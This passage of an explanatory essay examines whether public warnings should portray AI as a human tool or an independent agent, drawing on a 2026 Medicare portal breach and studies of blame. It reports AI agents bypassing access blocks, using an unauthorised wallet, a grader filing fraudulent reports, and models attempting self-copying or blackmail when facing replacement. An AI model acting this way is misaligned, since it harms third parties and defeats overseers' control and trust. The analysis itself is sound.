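# Tool of Human Agency or Independent Threat: How to Describe AI in Public Risk Communication

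## The dispute over how to describe AI risk, and the terms it uses

Public risk communication is the work of telling people about a danger so that they can judge it and do something about it. When the danger is artificial intelligence (AI), whoever writes the message has to choose a subject for the sentence. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran a research model that got into a restricted Australian government health portal in June 2026, and took nearly three months to tell the agency in charge. Or: an AI agent working on a health research task in June 2026 hacked into an Australian government health portal and opened files that were not public. (An agent here is a program that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one.)

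News reports of the same incident differed in whether they presented the company or its AI agent as the actor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and the company's notice to 10 September, and adds that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. Someone who saw only that headline would have learned that a company was slow to disclose the access. James Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) made the agent the subject, so its headline told readers about a hack by a machine. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* mentioned both, with the phrase "an AI agent developed by OpenAI".

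A tool portrayal describes people or companies as acting and AI as what they use. An agent portrayal describes the AI system itself as acting, deciding or threatening. Agent portrayals often come with anthropomorphic language, which gives AI human abilities or traits such as thinking or wanting, but a writer can use one without much of the other. For example, "the agent opened the files" is much less anthropomorphic than "the agent wanted the files". The two portrayals can also overlap. Even the company-first sentence above describes a model getting into a portal, because in the news accounts the model did this, not an employee.

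### The exchange of 1960 and the statements of 2023

The dispute predates today's AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued against what he took to be the popular view that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, so its makers can always step in and change course. His counterexample was an IBM program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person might not have foreseen.

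Wiener added two premises that turned this into a warning. The first is that machines work faster than people can follow, so human criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. The second is that a machine pursues its purpose literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that has learned war from a war game may win on points while the country is lost. Wiener advised making quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

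Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces a passage in which he objected that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

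Wiener and Samuel did not fully address each other's arguments. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will, if it had a badly stated goal and a head start. With his phrase about subsidiary intentions, Samuel nearly concedes that a machine can end up pursuing something its programmer never wrote down. But Wiener had invited the objection, because in the same article he compares the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up managing a Roman master, and a slave has a will. Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called that paper level-headed, in contrast to the 1960 article, because Wiener had seen no great harm in computers when he wrote it.

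Meanwhile, magazines and films took up the fear. Gilbert Burck opened his 1964 *Fortune* feature, *Will the computer outwit man?*, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), the historian Sungook Hong counts *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Colossus*, in which a defence computer enslaves its makers, among the films that pictured technology out of control. Many readers have these images in mind when they read any message about AI.

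The dispute became prominent in public debate in the spring of 2023. In March, according to Sara Goudarzi (2023), more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. They called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The text appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The letter cited, among other works, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", an influential paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

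Its authors, who include the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected within days. DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, published their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, in which they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" already exist and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes more of the statement. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from them. They argued that the race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path" and resulted from decisions that companies made for profit.

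On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The 22-word statement doesn't specify who or what would cause extinction: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. "Extinction from AI" covers both AI turning against people and people using AI against each other, which may have made the statement easier to sign. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was less neutral, quoting the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, on the risk that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence".

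Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of Gebru's institute, replied directly that summer in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by scheduling software and discrimination in housing, and accused AI companies of steering regulators away from these harms and toward imaginary scenarios. Two terms from that exchange recur in every later one. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the damage AI already does or is plausibly starting to do, such as bias, job loss and harm to children. Some people declined to choose between them. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, speaking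 for a policy group whose members held that both deserve urgent attention.

### Three positions

On the tool view, AI is a set of products, and a warning should name whoever makes, sells and uses them. Bender and Hanna hold this view, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, denying that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank, gives the most practical version. Legal wording in which an AI system "makes a decision" blurs the difference between the software producing an output and an institution deciding to rely on it. It also obscures the people who chose the data, the objective and the threshold. The commentary therefore recommends keeping "decide" for the human or institutional act, and replacing "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that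 names the contractor, the face-matching algorithm, the developer and the conditions of use.

Hendrycks's phrase about future AIs belongs to the independent-threat view. Its holders accept that companies build the systems, but think that past some level of capability the builders' intentions no longer determine what a system does. They therefore think a message that mentions only the builders leaves out the main danger. They recognize Wiener as a predecessor. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI risk have long gathered, notes how strongly Wiener's 1960 article overlaps with the forum's themes. A holder of this view would tell the Medicare story with the agent as its subject and would consider the company's delay less important.

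The third position is that people are building systems that may act on their own, and that a warning should say both things. The March 2023 letter roughly took this position, since its signatories feared the systems and addressed their demand to the laboratories. Developers now describe their own products in a similar way. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out rules for disclosing cases of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended), together with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". The framework attributes the behaviour to the models and makes the company responsible for reporting it. A description that includes both can still strongly emphasise one. A day later Emily Forlini (2026) covered the same six reports for *Fortune* in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents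 going rogue*. "Going rogue" suggests rebellion, while "misalignment" suggests a mechanical fault that needs adjusting. Which of the three positions is accurate depends on what the systems can do, which is a separate question from how an audience interprets the words.

### Who acts, and how much hope is left

The choice between describing AI as a tool and as an agent determines who acts in a message. It is separate from how much hope the message leaves, though people often treat it as a choice between calm and alarm. A doom-oriented message dwells on catastrophe and includes little or nothing about prevention. A solutions-oriented message may describe an equally grim danger, but it gives much of its space to what can reduce that danger. In the table, the danger stays the same and only the actor and the outlook change.

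| | Doom-oriented | Solutions-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Tool portrayal | "Companies are gambling with all our lives by racing to build ever stronger AI, and no one is going to stop them." | "Companies are gambling with all our lives by racing to build ever stronger AI, and a law that makes them pass outside safety tests first would rein them in." |
| Agent portrayal | "AI will outwit us and take control, and by the time we notice it will be too late." | "AI could outwit us and take control, and inspectors with the power to halt its training can catch the warning signs in time." |

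Real messages include the less expected combinations. The Center for AI Safety's press release portrays AI as an agent but is also quite hopeful, since Hendrycks recalls that the world "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war". A tool portrayal can also be hopeless, as in the claim that the big firms always get their way.

Research has not always separated who acts from how things end, either. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) describe two categories commonly used in studies of technology news: "social progress", in which a technology solves problems and improves life, and "Pandora's box", in which its effects are out of control or catastrophic. In American coverage from March to October 2020, they found social progress in 55% of cases and Pandora's box in 33%. They also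 cite an earlier experiment by Bingaman's team, in which people who read a social progress text supported AI more than people who read a Pandora's box text. Support was lowest when the Pandora's box text came with pictures of menacing film robots. Because the Pandora's box category combines who acts ("out of control") with how things end ("catastrophic"), a result for the whole category cannot show communicators which of the two produced the effect.

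### Terms for the evidence

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from psychology and communication research, and a town on a river that floods will do to illustrate it.

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out and others recede. For example, a mayor can blame the same flood on the river or on ten years of neglected drains. In the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition, which Brewer and colleagues quote, a frame may promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. The choice between describing AI as a tool or as an agent mostly concerns the cause, while the choice between emphasizing doom or solutions mostly concerns what to do.

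A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by arousing fear of a harm, such as a poster that shows a flooded street and advises people to buy insurance. Whether people follow the advice may depend on their sense of efficacy, which comes in three kinds. Response efficacy is the belief that the remedy works, for example that sandbags keep water out. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the remedy oneself. A resident with a bad back may lack it even if they believe sandbags work. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can succeed, as when neighbours think they can get the council to raise the embankment. Collective efficacy matters a great deal for AI because hardly anyone can make a frontier model safer alone.

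Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is settled and nothing people do will change it, so there is no point in acting. A message does not have to be frightening to encourage it. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a paper on stories of AI's inevitability, traces a similar loss of agency to accounts in which technology advances independently of human activity and interests, and enthusiasts tell such stories as readily as anyone.

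Salience is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them. Nearly everyone in a town may tell a pollster that flooding is serious, but still vote based on rents and schools.

A survey experiment is a survey in which researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. Suppose a coin toss decides which residents get the river leaflet and which get the drains leaflet. If the drains group is angrier with the council, the leaflet is the likely reason. If residents had picked their own leaflet, those already angry might have picked the drains one. Survey experiments usually record answers given minutes after reading, and giving an answer is very different from voting or donating.

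To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers report a standardised effect, written *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. Suppose the drains group rates its anger at an average of 4.6 on a seven-point scale and the river group at 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then *d* = (4.6 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.4. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 66% of the drains group are angrier than the average member of the river group. The figure would be 50% if the two leaflets had the same effect. A *d* of 0.4 is therefore a visible shift, although the two groups' answers still mostly overlap.

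### What a message is for

These measures can show whether a message worked only once someone has decided what it was meant to do. A communicator may want to inform, raise concern, win support for a policy or prompt action, and the campaigns of 2023 had different aims. Michael Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, reports that Hendrycks released the extinction statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", which is a wish to inform. The organisers also hoped to widen the range of views that people can voice in respectable debate, according to the announcement *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*. That aim is closer to raising concern. The March letter called for a particular policy lasting a set number of months. Prompting action would mean getting readers to do something themselves, such as writing to a legislator or joining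 a group.

A message can serve one of these goals well and another badly. The extinction statement put a neglected danger on the agenda in a form that Hinton and the head of OpenAI could both sign, partly because it proposed no measure a legislator could vote on. A leaflet that terrifies readers without offering a remedy may make them more concerned but less likely to help the cause. A campaign focused only on reckless companies might win votes for a strict liability law but leave its supporters unaware that an AI system could do something its makers never intended.

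## Deciding whether tool or independent threat is the accurate description

A false description can move readers but still fail as risk communication, because people act on the cause they are given. If a mayor blames the drains when the embankment is failing, the town may clean the drains and still flood. Naming the wrong actor in an AI incident does similar damage. Readers who think company staff ordered a break-in will ask for a law against such orders, which would not stop a model that breaks in without being told to, while others who think a machine has turned on humanity may never ask why its makers left it connected to the internet.

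Any event has many true descriptions, and communicators can choose among them for clarity or effect. But they must rule out descriptions that are false or misleading before testing which of the rest works best.

### Four questions and three levels

"AI" covers both a face-matching program and an agent that searches the web for hours, so neither view is likely to be right about all of it. It makes more sense to judge one system, or one incident, at a time. Four questions do most of the work:

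1. Who set the goal? Look for the person who typed the instruction or the team that defined the task.
2. Who chose the means? If someone at the company could have listed the steps beforehand, or approved them as they came, people chose. If staff had to read the logs afterwards to learn what the steps were, the system chose.
3. Who could have stopped it? The answer may include whoever granted the access, whoever had the job of watching and whoever ran the computers on the receiving end.
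4. Who profits from the system, and who answers for it when it goes wrong?

A case falls at one of three levels of autonomy, depending on who chooses the goal and the means. At level one, people choose both. If a benefits office programs its software to reject every claim above a certain income, the office has made the decision, and "the algorithm cut off your payments" hides the role of the official who set the limit. At level two, people choose the goal and the AI system chooses the means, as when a researcher asks an agent for spending figures and the agent works out where to look. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" describe this level fairly well. At level three, the system also chooses the goal. The tool portrayal is accurate at level one and the agent portrayal at level three. At level two, each is half right, so a message needs to mention both the people and the system.

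Level two covers choices of means as different as opening one search result instead of another and getting around an access block, so a description should also make clear whether anyone had authorised the means.

Level three is hard to recognise. An agent that resists a shutdown to finish its assignment is still only choosing how to carry out that assignment. It would have a goal of its own if it kept resisting after its operators had cancelled the assignment. One of Forlini's headlines in September 2026 mentioned an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient". That would be level three only if the agent did it for a goal of its own, rather than because the obligation interfered with its task.

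The level does not depend on who could have stopped the system or who profits from it. Communicators still have to identify these people at every level, because those are the people they can ask to change something.

### The case for the tool view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for describing AI as a tool in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They mean the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They argue that capability alone does not give a system power, because people decide what to connect it to and what to let it do. In their view, engineers can control a system without giving it good values, by limiting its access to what the task needs, monitoring it and building in ways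 to halt it, as they do with other hazardous machinery. They also expect bad behaviour to come to light in minor jobs first, because businesses are slow to trust important work to anything unproven.

The tool view also relies on the premise that people choose a system's objective, data and deployment, which underlies Brookings' advice on legal wording. The commentary adds that companies have a commercial motive for saying otherwise, because they sell more by calling products agentic and look less responsible if "the system decided". The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr makes the same complaint in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, and notes that nobody calls industrial machines "strong", although they lift far more than people can.

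This is a good argument against "wants" and "lies" but a weaker one against "acts". Brookings itself points out that in early AI research an agent was a system that selected actions in an environment to optimise a performance measure. That definition doesn't require an inner life, and a program that picks its own next step literally meets it. The premise about objectives also covers only who set the goal. A company can choose the objective, the data and the deployment and still have no idea how the system will pursue that objective.

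### The case for the threat view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the starkest case for "independent threat" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow a modern AI system more than they build it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do. Training for success on hard tasks favours systems that push past obstacles, and the book uses "wanting" to describe this behaviour. The system may end up pursuing something only loosely related to what its trainers rewarded, much as people evolved to eat energy-rich food and now enjoy artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system far more capable than people, pursuing something nobody intended, would prevail over humanity, and they expect human extinction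 to follow.

Yoshua Bengio is less certain of the outcome but describes a similar mechanism. When he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer models, Fortune (2025) quoted him listing deception, hacking and self-preservation among the behaviours of current frontier models. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI can lie, hack and blackmail* reports that he compares developing AI to raising a "cute baby tiger" whose adult nature nobody can fully predict. Bengio thinks that models can absorb drives such as self-preservation from the human writing they imitate. He cites experiments in which models tried to copy themselves to other computers, or to blackmail an engineer, when they detected that they were going to be replaced.

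Those experiments come closest to level three, since nobody assigned survival as a goal. They do not show whether survival was an end for the model or a means of completing the task it already had. Bengio's argument does not depend on the answer, because an agent that blackmails someone is dangerous even if it does so only to complete its task.

### What the cases of 2026 can settle

Both views can now be checked against a public record. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October. The earliest dates from January and most from May or June. OpenAI had just added four of the cases, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

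In one incident, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. The question of whether this was "ethical" came up several times in the model's written reasoning, but the model went ahead. In another, a model needed to make a payment during a test and used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Its reasoning described the money as "effectively abandoned". In both cases, people set the task and the model chose means that nobody had authorised, which puts the incidents at level two. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) uses the cautious label "safety incident" for the September batch, but that label doesn't name an actor.

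Forlini quotes Bengio's explanation that training rewarded such conduct: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway". OpenAI's report on the hospital data fits this explanation, since the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct. Both sides can accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor would see a fault in equipment that people built and can repair, while Yudkowsky and Soares would see an instance of the general problem, in which developers reward one thing, get another and find out later.

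The tool and threat views differ on whether repairs will hold. If the tool view is right, incidents should become rarer once developers restrict access and fix the graders. On the threat view, the behaviour will come back in new forms, and more capable models will hide it better. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. These changes provide a rough test, but there is little evidence so far. In the latest case, from 6 October, one of the graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. If the number of published cases falls, that could mean better behaviour or worse detection.

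The record is awkward for one part of *AI as Normal Technology*. The misbehaviour came to light before release, roughly as the essay would lead one to expect, but the models were already on the live internet and outsiders bore the consequences. The record supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about persistence and unforeseen methods, but it contains nothing that could test their claim that a much more capable system would kill everyone. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an official assessment from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, takes a position between the two. It expects AI systems to keep behaving in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control", and it proposes fairly ordinary remedies, such as reporting duties and better cyber defence.

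The combined description is the accurate one for the research agents of 2026, but the tool portrayal still fits much everyday software. A warning about level three is a forecast, so it should include words like "could" and "if".

### The Medicare portal, told three ways

The main facts of the Australian incident are not in dispute. At a press conference on 24 September, Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicine, and that the model was repeatedly blocked before it found a way round the blocks (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The portal involved is a public-facing site for data such as spending figures, and neither Albanese nor OpenAI knew of any evidence that any individual was harmed.

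Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament, adds that the agent had already failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but took almost another month to email Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

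A journalist asked Albanese whether the AI had originated the inquiry or whether a state actor was behind it. OpenAI's researchers set the goal, which was mundane, and the model chose the means. OpenAI could have stopped the breach by keeping the model off the live internet, as it later did, or by watching runs as they happened. Services Australia could have stopped it by finding the weakness first; Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reports that the breach exposed a series of gaps in the country's cyber defences. OpenAI stands to profit from the models and has answered for this one, at least verbally. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for what "our models" had done, and according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, its chief strategy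 officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to members of parliament. The incident therefore belongs at level two, with unauthorised means.

A tool story might run:

In June 2026 OpenAI broke into an Australian government statistics portal while using an experimental AI model to research medical spending. It had put the model on the live internet without its usual safeguards. OpenAI knew about the break-in by August and told the government in September.

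The story's dates are all right, but "OpenAI broke into" suggests that somebody at the company decided to break in. The story omits that the model found its own way past the blocks, so readers could conclude that honest staff would have been enough protection.

An agent story covers exactly that gap and opens others:

In June 2026, an AI agent looking for figures on medical spending ran into blocks on Australian government websites. It kept trying and, without being told to, found a way into a Medicare statistics portal and opened files that were not public.

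OpenAI has vanished, and with it the missing safeguards and the late notice. A reader has nobody to complain to.

The combined story takes more words:

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers assigned an experimental AI model to research medical spending and gave it access to the live internet without the usual safeguards. When Australian government websites blocked the model, it bypassed the blocks without being told to and opened non-public files in a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI knew by August and told the government in September.

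This version still leaves out the weakness in the portal, the apparent lack of harm to individuals, and the possibility that training had rewarded this kind of persistence. A longer piece should add the apparent lack of harm first, because otherwise the word "Medicare" will make many readers think of their own records.

A single word can make an otherwise careful description misleading. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the prime minister's media release in November referred to "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites. "Rogue" wrongly suggests rebellion, since the trouble was that the agent stuck to its assignment. An expert quoted by the science news site Scimex on a "rogue AI" incident thought the label also hid the real story, which was "economics, geopolitics and governance". But the same expert described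 how an agent had adapted step by step while pursuing its assigned goal, so even an account that leaned towards treating AI as a tool needed the agent as a subject.

### If the AI acted on its own, is nobody responsible?

Portraying AI as an agent does not by itself excuse companies from responsibility for what it does. Much of the resistance to such portrayals comes from a fear that it does, on the reasoning that if the AI acted on its own and a machine cannot be morally responsible, then nobody is. This reasoning wrongly assumes that only whoever performs an act can be responsible for its results.

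Suppose a man keeps a tiger in his garden and it escapes and mauls a neighbour. The tiger acted on its own, perhaps while the man was asleep, but he is still responsible because he brought it there, knew what kind of animal it was, and could have built a better cage. American courts have long gone further, holding keepers of wild animals liable for injuries the animals cause even when the keepers took care. The tiger's independence increases the owner's duty, because an animal that did only what he commanded would need little containment. Bengio's baby tiger analogy has the same implication for AI developers, who have less excuse than the tiger's owner because they also trained the system.

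Unlike a tiger's owner, a developer may have been unable to foresee what its model would do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The argument has some force for the first incident of a kind. But foreseeing the kind of harm is usually enough for responsibility, and a tiger's owner need not predict which neighbour will be hurt. The PM&C review points out that incidents of this nature "were warnings months ago", and every case that OpenAI publishes makes the next one harder to call a surprise. The tiger comparison is weakest where there is no clear owner, for instance when thousands of people run copies of a freely available model. Even then, people are still responsible, though responsibility is harder to enforce because it is spread among several of them.

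California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in a civil suit that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this provision. The bill passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 and became law on 13 October 2025, as LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records, and the law firm Baker Botts dates its effect from 1 January 2026.

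AB 316 does less than some summaries suggest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, stresses that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. The committee found no example of a defendant who had won with the autonomy argument. Its example of an attempt is Air Canada, which told a tribunal that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" after the chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a bereavement discount. The tribunal made the airline pay $812.02. Two business groups objected that the bill might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, but the enacted text expressly allows evidence on all three.

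A developer sued in California therefore cannot blame the machine for the harm, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Australia is considering a similar approach in criminal law. Bot Mutiny reports that the review's recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which would hold a company responsible for what it allowed to happen. As of 10 November, the government had accepted all 18 recommendations but had not created any new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

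Lawmakers seem to see no conflict between describing AI as an agent and holding humans responsible. Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the Californian law by citing cases in which "AI has coaxed children into self-harm", then turned immediately to accountability. Albanese described an agent that had infiltrated a website and, a few sentences later, rebuked the company's chief executive. The two ideas are logically compatible, but experiments are needed to show whether ordinary readers also keep both in mind.

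## How naming AI or people as the actor changes what readers conclude

In 2020, when Covid vaccines were scarce, Stanford Medical Center's priority list included only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Many residents were treating patients on the front lines, yet the list included some administrators and remote workers. The leadership apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms". At least 100 residents protested, and some chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding signs that read "We don't trust them". "Them" could have meant the software or the people who had relied on it. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, uses the episode to introduce the worry that people in charge can scapegoat AI.

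Researchers have since tested whether a description can shift blame in this way. Some changed only the grammar of a text, some gave the AI a personality, and some changed the events in the story. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because these changes are so different.

### Changing the grammar

Linguists had reason to expect that grammar would affect what readers conclude. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, people read about a restaurant fire involving a Mrs. Smith. They blamed her more, and thought she owed more money, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Another team later got the same result.

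In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students at the University of South Carolina read a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version presented the AI as an agent, the grammatical subject that did things, and the other presented it as an instrument. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company that created it and the patients were.

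Overall, students rated the company most responsible, with an average of 70, against 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients. These averages did not differ between the two versions. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide because the ratings clustered at a few values. For the AI, the most common answers were 0, 50 and 100, so the average of 49 does not show how sharply the students disagreed. They therefore used a regression based on the order of the ratings and included each student's experience with AI.

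In that analysis, students held the company less responsible when the wording made the AI the agent, and the effect was stronger among those with more AI experience. Only those with little experience also held the AI more responsible. Petersen and Almor suggest that experienced students were unwilling to treat a program as a person, but that the wording still changed who they thought had caused the harm. They conclude that such wording is dangerous because it can lead even experienced people to excuse AI companies.

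The evidence for this strong conclusion is thin. By the paper's figures, chance alone would produce a company effect this large about 4 times in 100, just under the usual cutoff of 5. "Experienced" is also relative, since half the students rated their AI experience at 10 or less out of 100. The result is reason to take the worry seriously, but it is too weak to base a campaign on.

### Giving the AI a name and a dog

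Joo changed more than the grammar by describing the AI as a character. The data come from January and February 2022, before ChatGPT, so few participants would have talked to a modern chatbot.

In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI system that put high-status people first in the queue for vaccines, or one that censored important news. Some read that the vaccine system was called Tay and was a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and likes coffee, hiking and *Star Wars*. Others read about a nameless program. The human-like descriptions raised blame on the AI by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. Blame on the programmers, the company and the government also rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

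In another experiment, 101 people read about an AI system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. This time the text also explained what the company, the programmer and an AI management team had done. When the text described the AI as "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions, readers assigned more of the responsibility to the AI (*d* = 0.35) and less to the company (*d* = −0.34).

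The two experiments measured blame differently. In the Tony experiment, each reader had to divide 100% among the five parties, so any extra share for the AI had to come out of another party's share. In the Tay experiment, readers rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone less. In a correlational study of 180 people, which also used shares of 100%, people who saw the AI as more human-like again assigned less responsibility to the company. Joo advises caution for this reason.

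The Tony result is also weaker than it looks. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values to about 8% and 9%, above the usual 5% threshold. Joo also had not predicted which of the human parties would benefit. Across the studies, people consistently blame an AI more when they see a mind in it. Whether they then blame the company less seems to depend on whether the question forces them to choose. Even with Tony in the story, the company got more of the blame than the AI.

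A reader deciding whether to support a law on AI testing does not have to divide a fixed amount of blame between AI and people. Some real decisions do force a tradeoff, as when a court divides damages among several defendants or a newspaper has room for only one headline.

### A larger test of wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a much bigger experiment between January and May 2026. The final sample was 815 Americans with no background in computer science, of whom 718 read matched texts. Each person read seven or eight pages from published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Each set of articles had an anthropomorphic and a non-anthropomorphic version.

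The researchers replaced verbs that suggest human abilities and turned AI from the doer into an instrument. In one version, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems either "make predictions" or are algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". The experiment therefore tested anthropomorphic language and the portrayal of AI as an agent together.

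Participants answered survey questions before and after reading, and their answers counted only if they got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. The survey measured 13 outcomes, covering responsibility for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

The team analysed them using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed answers are under one hypothesis than under its rival. It can therefore support the claim that a treatment had no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find an effect. The team counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong.

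With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes by factors of 3.8 to 9.2, including 6.4 for the responsibility of developers and 7.1 for loss of control. The evidence was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For the technologies separately, it favoured no effect on 7 outcomes in the language model texts and 10 in the recommendation system texts, and was inconclusive on most of the rest.

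A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues treated an eighth of a scale's width, or half a point on a five-point scale, as a small but meaningful effect. When they repeated the separate analyses with an expected effect half that size, only 2 of the 13 outcomes for language models and 3 for recommendation systems still passed the threshold of 3. The results are therefore evidence against a sizeable effect of wording, but they do not rule out a small one. The team adds that small effects could matter if they reach millions of people or build up over years of reading that AI "thinks" and "decides".

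Similarly, a 2024 study cited by Hou and colleagues found that anthropomorphic descriptions made no overall difference to people's trust in AI products. Emily Bender, a leading critic of such language, co-wrote the study. The result weakens the claim that replacing anthropomorphic verbs will change public opinion. It does not refute Bender's objection, since a verb can be misleading even if it doesn't affect readers' trust.

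### The Doomsday text

To check whether half an hour of reading can change people's minds about AI, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive.

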